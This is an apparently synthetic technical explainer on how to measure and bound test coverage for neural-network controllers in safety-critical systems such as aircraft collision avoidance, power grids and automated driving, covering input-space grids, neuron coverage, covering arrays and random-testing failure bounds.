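# Test Coverage for Learned Safety-Critical Controllers with High-Dimensional Inputs

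## What does it mean to test enough of a learned controller's inputs?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system through a feedback loop. Sensors measure the system's state, the controller computes a command from those readings, an actuator such as a valve or a rudder carries out the command, and the sensors then measure the system again. In most aircraft, trains and power stations, people programmed the rules that turn readings into commands, and other people can check those rules.

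A learned controller is a general-purpose formula, usually a neural network, that has been fitted to data, so it has no written rules to check. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights. Some controllers learn from examples with known answers, such as camera images paired with the steering angle that a human driver chose. Others learn by trial and error, mostly in a simulator, where the training program reinforces commands that led to a high score. Either way, the result is a long list of weights, and nobody can tell from reading it what the controller will do next. Much of the evidence for the controller's safety therefore has to come from testing. Test coverage is the general term for how much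 of what could happen the tests have included.

### What counts as an input, and as a test

The number of separate quantities that a controller reads at one time is its input dimension. It varies enormously.

A collision-avoidance network can work with only five inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses HCAS, an open-source prototype that advises an aircraft to turn left or right when another comes too near. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the bearing, the relative heading, the time until the closest approach, and its previous advice. The two airspeeds would make seven inputs, but the prototype fixes both at 200 feet per second. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. An optimisation program has already computed the correct advice and put it in a large table, and the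 network is meant to save memory. For ACAS X, the full system that inspired the prototype, the raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

Controllers for electricity grids take far more inputs. One task in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power systems for trial-and-error learning, has 33 buses (the nodes of the grid) and 32 branches connecting them. The controller receives the voltage at every bus and two kinds of power flow on every branch, which makes 97 numbers, plus other entries. *RL2Grid* (2025), a similar benchmark, includes grids with up to 118 buses. Connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines, and the controller receives two numbers per line, so it has at least 234 inputs before counting generators and loads.

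Controllers that use cameras can have far more inputs. A well-known driving dataset from the online school Udacity has frames of 480 by 640 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A steering network that took in a whole frame would have 921,600 inputs and output a single angle.

A test can be a single reading. The tester gives HCAS one combination of its five values and compares the advice with the table, or shows the steering network one frame and compares the angle with the driver's. But a controller works in a loop, where each command affects the next reading. A steering error too small to matter in any single frame can take the car off the road if it persists for ten seconds. So a test can also be a whole trajectory, from a starting state to an end, which passes or fails as a unit. In *PowerZooJax*, the voltage has to stay within its band at every bus in every half-hour slot. A simulated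 day should be reported as one test with 48 readings, not as 48 tests of how the controller gets through a day.

The University of York's guidance *Verification of the learned model* lets testers use a simulator, the real system or a mix of the two. It requires test data separate from the training data, since good results on examples used in training are weak evidence about new ones.

### Two meanings of "enough"

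No controller works everywhere, so a claim about coverage must specify the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) quotes the definition for driving automation from the engineering society SAE, which covers limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as road and traffic features. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) builds the ODD for an automatic train from tracks, signals, road crossings, weather and anything that may be moving near the line.

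Inside the boundary some situations are common and others rare. The operational profile is the probability with which each of them occurs in real use. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act, such as an encounter with another aircraft, and the failure probability per demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly occurring one. If situation *i* makes up a share π_i of all demands and the controller fails in a fraction f_i of its occurrences, then

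$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_i \pi_i f_i .$$

A figure of this kind usually becomes evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

"We have tested enough" can mean that the tests cover every region of the ODD. Engineers divide the input space into cells and report region coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one test. This is the right measure for finding kinds of situations that nobody has tested. It does not measure frequencies, and one passed test in a cell is weak evidence that the controller would pass elsewhere in that cell.

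Testing enough can also mean running enough tests to put an upper bound on the failure rate. The tester draws situations at random from the operational profile and counts failures, which is what an operator needs to estimate how often the system will fail in service. But random tests can miss rare situations. A situation that arises on one in a million demands has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 random tests, so a controller could pass every test and still fail whenever that situation arises.

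Confusing the two leads to wrong numbers even in trivial cases. Wiesbrock imagines a network that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each take 1,000 pictures, one with 900 cats and 100 dogs, the other with the proportions reversed. Both cover cats and dogs thoroughly, but they report accuracies of 94% and 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the formula above gives a failure probability there of 0.429 × 0.15 + 0.571 × 0.05, or about 9.3%, and the accuracy would be 90.7%.

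Specialists disagree about which meaning of "enough" should come first. Wiesbrock holds that a clever selection of input combinations yields no valid result without statistical information about the environment. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, makes the opposite complaint, that developers accumulate miles driven without measuring which conditions those miles included. Its example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which took a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Both concerns are valid, and both apply to safety-critical controllers. Wiesbrock asks for tests that are both complete over the ODD and representative of it.

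Whether a learned controller can be tested completely depends heavily on the number of inputs. Christensen and colleagues achieved this in a limited sense for a network with five inputs. They compared the network with a table at every grid point and stored the disagreements in a small table of corrections, but the resulting guarantee does not cover values between grid points. For camera scenes on roads and railways, Sahu and Carlan call a test set covering all real situations infeasible because its size would be exponential.

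### Why code coverage does not carry over

Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have long measured how much of the program their tests exercise rather than what share of the inputs they cover. The simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of program statements that at least one test has run. Life-critical aviation software must meet a stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make every decision in the code take every possible outcome and show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

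Three tests satisfy MC/DC for the rule "alert if the other aircraft is near and closing": near and closing (alert), near but not closing (no alert), and closing but not near (no alert). Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that each condition affects the result. MC/DC is appealing because the number of tests grows slowly as conditions are added. A rule that joins ten conditions with "and" needs eleven tests, while trying every combination of true and false would take 1,024. Even so, NIST estimates that meeting the criterion costs 85% to 90% or more of a typical software development budget.

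The method assumes that a program's behaviour lies in the decisions written into its code. A neural network's code is little more than a loop that multiplies and adds, and the same few lines run whether the aircraft should turn left or right. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for most of the systems tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. A tester can therefore reach full code coverage and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves.

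Certification faces a related obstacle because the aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement down to the code and back. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), this tracing fails at the weights, which come from training and correspond to no line of the requirements document. This problem affects language models and control networks alike. The paper adds that AI systems may give different outputs for the same input. That objection applies to language models, whose word choice is partly random, but has little force against a control network with fixed weights and no random step, because its outputs repeat exactly.

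### Neuron coverage and the evidence on it

Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement. If the logic of a network lies in its neurons, they reasoned, a tester should count neurons where a software tester counts statements. A neuron is covered once its output, which testers often rescale to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a chosen threshold *t* on at least one test. For a set of tests *T* and a network with neurons *N*,

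$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} \text{out}(n,x) > t\,\}|}{|N|} .$$

In a toy network of six neurons, an input that pushes four of them above zero gives a coverage of 0.67 at a threshold of *t* = 0. If only one of the four exceeds 0.75, coverage at *t* = 0.75 is 0.17.

DeepXplore, the tool that came with the proposal, alters ordinary inputs step by step to make inactive neurons fire and to make several networks built for the same task disagree. It found thousands of real errors in 15 networks. One steering network turned left correctly at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when shown a slightly darker version of the same image. Finer criteria soon followed. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count the sections reached, others record which neurons are most active in each layer, and one is a version of MC/DC for clusters of neurons.

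High coverage may have had little to do with finding those faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and adds that misbehaviour still turned up beyond that point. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the earlier successes to the search for inputs that fool the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that methods which follow the network's gradient towards an error beat the coverage-driven ones. But they also found that retraining on gradient-found errors failed to repair the defects that coverage-driven search had uncovered, so the two kinds of search may reach different faults.

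Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these early experiments in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard attack methods, which make small changes to an image until the network errs, to also raise neuron coverage by a controllable amount. This gave them 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, two of which steer cars. For each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. The correlation was strong and positive in 2 cases and negative in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one trial, they raised the coverage of a suite of handwritten digits, balanced across the ten digits, by about 40%, and the network classified 45% of the images as "8".

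They also give a reason to expect this. A network of *n* neurons has 2^n patterns of active and inactive neurons, but the single pattern in which every neuron is active already gives full coverage. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, one picture containing both covers both neurons, even if the tester never tries a stop sign on an empty road.

All those images were manipulated, and neuron coverage might do better on natural inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) addresses this possibility, as well as the objection that errors with the same cause should count as one fault. The experimenters grouped misclassified images by similarity and treated each group as a fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. They correlated seven coverage measures with the number of faults found, on six networks and with test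 sets of five sizes. Most correlations were weak or not significant. On four of the networks, the 20 correlations for plain neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and 2 were significant. A measure of how varied the images were, which uses nothing from inside the network, did somewhat better, with significant correlations of 0.26 to 0.39 on three of those four networks.

Results from 2026 on newer criteria and newer networks do not support neuron coverage either. The leading successor, Neural Coverage or NLC, drops the threshold and measures how widely neuron outputs spread and vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage measure, because coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a maximum so that testers know when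 to stop. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the original tests. NLC avoids such drops by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

Kim and colleagues also defend coverage by arguing that a suite made up only of extreme cases may expose many faults while covering little, so a weak link between coverage and faults found does not by itself disqualify a measure. That is a fair point, but they too describe the purpose of a coverage criterion as making sure that the tests catch most faults. A measure that cannot be shown to serve that purpose is weak evidence in a safety argument.

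Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on five transformer language models. Inputs that cause errors and inputs with harmless random noise raised coverage by amounts that differed by 0.32%. The criteria seem to measure mostly whether an input is new. They tracked the variety of a test set reasonably well, in 26 of 33 configurations by one measure and 30 of 33 by another, but using them to guide test generation raised the yield of error-causing inputs by less than 5%.

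Almost all of this evidence concerns networks that classify images or text, one input at a time, and there is much less on controllers that learned by trial and error. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) summarises an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues with two networks that play Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. High neuron coverage was not associated with high reward, and a controller could reach maximum coverage just by taking irrelevant actions. Two networks on a toy problem are limited evidence, and high reward does not mean freedom from faults, but the result agrees with the other evidence.

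In *Assured Autonomy*, slides for a workshop of the US nuclear regulator, Rick Kuhn of NIST calls neuron coverage an indirect measure with an unclear link to accuracy. He recommends measuring coverage of the input space directly and then checking whether the system handles all of it. Testers must then deal with the number of possible inputs, which code coverage had let them avoid.

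## How many tests does it take to visit every region of the input space?

To measure coverage of the input space directly, a tester first has to cut it into cells. Suppose the controller reads *d* inputs and the tester divides the range of each into *k* levels. Every level of one input can occur together with every level of the others, so the number of cells is

$$k \times k \times \dots \times k = k^d .$$

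With ten levels per input, two inputs give 100 cells, and each further input multiplies the total by ten, so twenty inputs give 10^20 cells. A simulator running a million tests a second would need more than three million years to test each cell once.

Using fewer levels does not help much. The controller of the 33-bus electricity grid in *PowerZooJax* receives at least 97 numbers. If the tester distinguished only "low" from "high" for each of them, the input space would still have 2^97 cells, or about 1.6 × 10^29.

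### How fine does the grid have to be?

The tester is not entirely free to choose the number of levels, because a passed test is evidence about the rest of its cell only if the system's behaviour changes slowly between nearby inputs. The Lipschitz condition makes this assumption exact by limiting how steep a function can be.

Let *m*(*x*) be the safety margin at input *x*, such as the distance by which two aircraft miss each other minus the smallest acceptable distance. The system fails when the margin is below zero. If the margin changes by at most *L* per unit change in input, and a test at *x* shows a margin of ε, no input closer to *x* than ε/*L* can cause a failure.

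Now scale every input to run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any single coordinate. Each test clears a cube with sides of length 2ε/*L*. Filling the whole space with such cubes takes about *L*/2ε of them along each axis, so the number of tests is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{L}{2\varepsilon} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^d .$$

*High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) gives this count for a closely related task, finding the lowest value of a function to within ε. In its example, *d* is 11, *L* is 2 and ε is 0.01, which makes 101^11 tests. At a million tests a second, that would take about 350 million years.

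Choosing the test points more carefully does not help in the worst case. If the tester leaves one cube empty, the margin could match every test result and still fall below zero in the middle of that cube, without changing faster than *L* allows. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves that a plain grid is essentially the best method for someone who can only run the system and observe the result. The exponent in that proof is the dimension of the set that the inputs come from, so it can be smaller than *d* if real inputs lie in a lower-dimensional part of the space.

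Control engineers use this approach for small systems. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that combine a grid of samples with a Lipschitz condition to guarantee a controller's safety with certainty rather than with high probability. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a sample-efficient method for certifying barrier functions, which mark out a set of safe states that the system never leaves. Even this method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

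A tighter bound on the steepness can still greatly reduce the number of tests. In one example in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), a new method allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. For three inputs, a grid that much coarser needs at least 216,000 times fewer tests.

The guarantee can fail if the value used for *L* is too low. Estimating *L* from pairs of samples gives only a lower bound, because the samples may miss the steepest slope, so a grid based on that estimate may be too coarse. Some controllers have no finite *L*, and then no grid, however fine, can rule out a failure between its points. For example, a collision-avoidance network switches abruptly from "turn left" to "turn right" at some boundary, and the distance by which the aircraft miss each other can jump there too.

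### A collision-avoidance system, cell by cell

VerticalCAS is the vertical counterpart of HCAS: it advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, used it to work out how a manufacturer could show complete coverage, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for in its guidance. The team, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), divided the five inputs like this:

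| Input | Range | Levels | Levels after fixing two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells in total** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

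Each height level spans 30 feet, a little less than the height of an Airbus A320. Giving the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed only one level each removed 99.7% of the cells.

The team then used physics to remove more. In this study, aircraft are in conflict if their vertical gap is below 100 feet at the closest approach. The other aircraft flies level, so only one's own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, it can close at most 53.3τ feet. A gap of more than 100 + 53.3τ feet therefore cannot shrink to 100 feet in time. Since the ODD ends at 1,500 feet, the largest gap that matters is

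$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

With ten seconds left, only altitude gaps of up to 633 feet matter, but with about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range does. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. By symmetry, this removes half of the 192,000 cells, and the altitude bound reduces the remaining 96,000 to 76,416.

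The altitude bound holds whatever the controller does, as long as the other aircraft stays level. If both aircraft could climb or descend at full speed, the gap could close twice as fast, and the bound would remove nothing beyond about 13 seconds.

The rule about aircraft moving apart is weaker, because the network's next advice can change whether they keep doing so. If one aircraft is above the other and climbing, a network that wrongly tells it to descend creates a conflict. Testing should find such errors, so it is hard to justify removing these cells when nobody has yet shown that the controller is correct.

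The DLR team's database of 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 rows per visited cell. Rows scattered evenly and independently would have missed only about seven cells. Of the 76,416 cells left after the physical constraints, the database covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the constraints removed 69% of the visited cells but 60% of all cells.

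Stefani and colleagues expected a low figure, since nobody had designed the earlier simulations for coverage. Their analysis produces a list of the 74,415 empty cells, each of which a tester can turn into a new scenario. It also shows that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage.

### What fixing two inputs leaves out

Fixing the two inputs divided the number of cells by 288, while the physical constraints divided it by about 2.5. Nearly all of the reduction therefore depends on whether those inputs matter. The DLR team dropped the previous advisory because it keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. They dropped the other aircraft's vertical speed because their scenarios held it constant.

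In the original neural version of the system, however, the previous advisory determines which network runs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a separately trained network for each of the nine possible previous advisories. If the tester merges those nine values into one level, a cell counts as visited once any of the nine networks has been tested there.

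*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows how many unsafe regions this can hide. It reports an exhaustive mathematical analysis of eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, again one per previous advisory, with the other aircraft in level flight. The analysis found that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, but that each of the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of unsafe advice. In one case, the network's instruction changed from climb to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

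The other aircraft's vertical speed also matters. When the analysis allowed that aircraft to climb or descend, it found unsafe advice even in the two networks that had passed. These may not be the networks behind DLR's database, but the two inputs have the same role in both sets. A tester who fixed those inputs at convenient values could fill every remaining cell, see no failure and approve an unsafe system.

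Whether the reduction from 55,296,000 tests to 76,416 was needed depends on what counts as a test. If a test is a single reading, the full set takes less than a minute at a million tests a second. Christensen and colleagues, at the same institute, ran their point-by-point check on the vertical system as well as on HCAS. If a test is a whole simulated encounter that takes one second to run, the full set takes 640 days and the reduced set takes 21 hours. Restoring only the nine previous advisories would raise the reduced total to 687,744 cells, or eight days of testing, which seems reasonable.

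Even a test in every grid cell could miss faults. A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of height, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time, and a single test samples one point in it. Stefani and colleagues refer to an older account of how tests reveal software faults, in which a test has to reach the fault, the fault has to change the program's internal state, and that change has to show up in the output. Visiting a cell achieves only the first step.

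Earlier work on a related system, summarised by Christensen and colleagues, addressed this by proving that a network agreed with its reference table throughout each cell. Even with both airspeeds fixed and the time to closest approach set to zero, the remaining three inputs produced 304,000 cells.

### Grids for a bearing and a stunt car

Other teams have kept the number of cells small by choosing few inputs. In 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report called ForMuLA. According to EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the report's main example is a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so the network does not control anything.

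ForMuLA proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. Requiring several examples is stricter than DLR's rule that one test covers a cell. But as Stefani and colleagues point out, the demonstration combined only mission pattern and operating environment, did not specify how fine the subspaces should be, and judged the result by eye.

ForMuLA also supports Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into *n* slices and places *n* tests so that every slice of every input contains exactly one. With twenty inputs and ten slices per input, ten tests visit every slice of each input but only ten of the 10^20 cells, or combinations of slices.

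Testing a complete grid of inputs is still an option for the simplest systems. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace talk (Cofer, 2023), includes high-resolution coverage of the ODD among its tools for some low-complexity networks. Cofer uses "low-complexity" for networks that take a small number of well-defined sensor readings rather than images.

A grid of tests on a stunt-driving controller shows what complete coverage can reveal. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) examined a controller that performs J-turns, in which the car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller chooses a schedule of commands and the conditions for switching from one to the next. Its developers had refined it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, and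 it succeeded 90.11% of the time under those conditions.

The test grid had six dimensions:

- four kinds of weather
- four waiting times between placing the car and starting the manoeuvre
- four reverse speeds at which the car begins to steer
- three headings at which it begins to counter-steer
- day or night
- three lengths of time for which the simulation continues afterwards

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations, and the team simulated all of them. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a half-circle and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed.

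That figure is not a success rate on the road, because the grid gives every combination equal weight and includes switching points deliberately set away from the trained values. The simulator was also unrealistic in places, with sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt.

Delaying the counter-steer helped the car complete the turn at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented it from doing so at 6 metres per second. Testing one setting at a time would have missed this interaction.

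Inputs that turn out not to matter also add trials to the grid. Success was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night, and the extra simulation time made equally little difference. The team had included time of day and simulation time as checks on the test set-up. Without them, the grid would have had 192 trials instead of 1,152.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then tried a search that used earlier results to choose each trial. It found 181 of the 195 successful combinations in 631 trials. By then it had tested every level of every dimension, so coverage measured one dimension at a time was 100%. Yet the search had missed two small regions of settings in which the manoeuvre sometimes worked.

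### Covering combinations instead of cells

Counting combinations of two or three inputs is a compromise between counting single levels and counting whole cells. For a chosen number *t*, *t*-way coverage is the share of value combinations of any *t* inputs that appear in at least one test. It counts single levels when *t* = 1 and whole cells when *t* = *d*.

*Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) gives an example with four on/off inputs, *a* to *d*, and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Four inputs form six pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 24. The tests include 19 of them, so the two-way coverage is 79%. The missing combinations include those in which *b* and *c* differ, because these two inputs have the same value in every test.

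A covering array is a set of tests, as small as possible, that includes every combination of *t* values. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends such arrays for testing the networks that detect and classify objects on the road. They can be surprisingly small. The following six tests cover every pair among ten on/off inputs, which have 1,024 combinations in all:

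| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every input is off in test 1, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each input is on in three of the other five tests, and no two inputs are on in the same three. Any two different sets of three tests out of five share at least one test, which covers "both on". Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, which covers "one on, the other off" in both directions.

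To see how the number grows, suppose the tester picks all the values at random. A particular combination of *t* values, each with *k* levels, appears in a given test with probability 1/*k*^t. There are C(*d*, *t*) · *k*^t combinations to cover, where C(*d*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* inputs out of *d*. After *N* tests, the expected number of missing combinations is less than

$$\binom{d}{t} k^t \, e^{-N/k^t} .$$

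Once this falls to one, at least one set of *N* tests must miss nothing. Solving for *N* gives

$$N = k^t \ln\!\left[\binom{d}{t} k^t\right],$$

which grows roughly as *k*^t log *d* when *t* and *k* stay fixed. The number of inputs, which was the exponent in the full grid, now appears only inside a logarithm. For ten levels per input, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Inputs | Every cell | Every pair | Every combination of six |
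|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | about 840 | about 19 million |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 990 | about 24 million |
| 97 | 10^97 | about 1,310 | about 35 million |

Covering pairs of inputs would thus take only a third more tests for the 97 readings from the electricity grid than for 20 inputs. This assumes the tester can set every input freely, which is not possible for voltages and power flows on connected lines.

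The guarantee depends on what the tester treats as an input. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a test method for AI systems that answer questions about pictures, alters both the images and the questions. If the image alteration is one factor and the question alteration is another, covering all pairs means trying every altered image with every altered question. If the tester instead splits each alteration into two factors, its type and its strength, a smaller array is enough, but it guarantees less. Numerical inputs require another choice because the tester must first divide them into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes. If a fault occupies only part of a level, a test elsewhere in that level can miss it.

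### Do failures depend on only a few inputs?

Covering arrays are useful if most failures depend on a few inputs at a time. Suppose a medical device fails whenever the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Any set of tests that covers every pair of levels for any two inputs will expose the fault, whatever values the other inputs take, provided that the levels match those limits.

NIST has evidence that ordinary software often fails in this way. Its researchers examined 15 years of US medical device recalls and found that a single factor caused about 65% of the software faults, and at most two factors caused 96%. Kuhn shows a similar pattern for web browsers, servers, databases and network software. The share of single-factor faults varied widely, but no known failure involved more than six factors.

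These figures cover only failures that someone noticed and traced to a cause. A failure that needs eight conditions at once is usually rarer and harder to diagnose, so it is less likely to enter the data. Kuhn also observes that as software gets more testing and more users, single-factor failures make up a smaller share of those that remain. A safety-critical system that has already passed thorough testing may therefore have faults that involve more factors than those in the average recalled device.

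An experiment in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found a much less favourable pattern in industrial embedded software. Tests that covered all pairs caught 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, rising to 57% for triples and 60% for combinations of four. Inserted faults may not resemble real ones, and some of the programs also depended on the timing of their inputs, which the tests did not vary systematically. Still, embedded software of this kind resembles a controller more than a web browser does.

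The NIST pattern may not carry over to neural networks. Kuhn reproduces the pattern with a model that starts from the number of conditions at each branch in a program's code. Programmers usually write decisions that involve only a few variables, so it makes sense that faults usually depend on only a few variables too. In a neural network, however, each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and nothing limits the network's mistakes to combinations of two or three inputs. Kuhn's slides list whether autonomous systems follow the pattern as an open question.

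There is little direct evidence, but it is mildly encouraging. NIST describes a network that learned to spot aeroplanes in satellite images, which were characterised by 12 features with three levels each. A version trained on 21,151 images from Southern California lost accuracy on images from Northern California, while a version trained on 10,849 northern images lost none on the southern ones.

The pairs of feature values in each set help explain this. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* concludes that the coverage measure could have predicted the result. But this is only one comparison between two datasets, and it concerns accuracy more than rare dangerous failures.

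In a rough check on the stunt-driving grid, one or two factors were enough to explain 720 of the controller's 957 failures, or 75%. All 288 trials with the shortest waiting time failed, which is a single-factor failure. Six combinations of reverse speed and heading also failed every time, accounting for another 432 failures. The rest may involve other pairs or larger combinations. This controller sets a schedule in advance and does not react to sensor readings moment by moment, so the result may not hold for controllers that do.

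For cameras, the number of tests depends on how the tester describes the input. In *DeepXplore*, a steering network turned into a guardrail because the image was slightly darker. That failure involves only one factor if the tester describes the scene by properties such as brightness, but hundreds of thousands of inputs if the tester describes it by pixels, far more than any covering array can handle. The NIST pattern can help with image-based controllers only if the tester has listed the right properties of the scene, and a covering array cannot reveal a property that is missing from the list.

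Another limitation, according to *TestifAI* (2026), is that existing combinatorial methods for neural networks produce varied tests but do not model how combined disturbances change the network's behaviour. A tester who has covered every pair of disturbances still has to guess what happens when three occur together.

Even if every failure did depend on a few factors, a covering array, like region coverage, would not give a failure rate. Suppose the ten on/off inputs in the table above are fault signals, each independently on for 1% of demands. All ten are off on about 90% of demands, but only one of the six tests has them all off. The other five tests each have six signals on at once, which happens on about two demands in ten billion. A controller that passes five of the six tests could therefore fail on most demands or on almost none, depending on which test it failed.

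## How many random tests does a claim about the failure rate need?

Random tests can bound the failure rate only if they are representative (drawn from the operational profile) and independent. Tests are independent if someone who knows the failure probability could not predict one test's outcome any better by learning another's.

Suppose the controller fails on a share *p* of all demands. It passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A controller that fails on one demand in ten, for example, has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 tests in a row. A tester who sees 29 passes can therefore rule out a failure probability of 0.1 or more at 95% confidence. For any other value of *p*, the tester needs

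$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is −2.996, while ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Ruling out a failure probability of 10^-4 takes 29,956 tests without a failure, and ruling out 10^-9 takes just under 3 billion. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A controller with a failure probability of *p* or more would pass such a run at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the controller's failure probability is below *p*, because that also depends on how plausible such a low failure probability was before the tests.

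The required number of tests does not depend on the number of inputs. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs and a steering network with 921,600 both need 29,956 tests for the same claim, regardless of how many cells a grid over their inputs would have.

A claim about the failure rate needs fewer tests because it is much weaker. It only limits how often the controller fails, so the tests may have missed a rare situation in which the controller always fails.

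### Where the number of inputs comes back

Testers need to know the operational profile before they can draw tests from it. With twenty inputs and ten levels each, a complete profile would assign a probability to each of 10^20 combinations. Wiesbrock instead asks engineers only for the frequency of each individual property and for rules that link properties, such as "it is warmer in summer than in winter". Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations. This makes a large profile manageable, but if the engineers forget a rule, the tests can still contain the wrong mix of situations.

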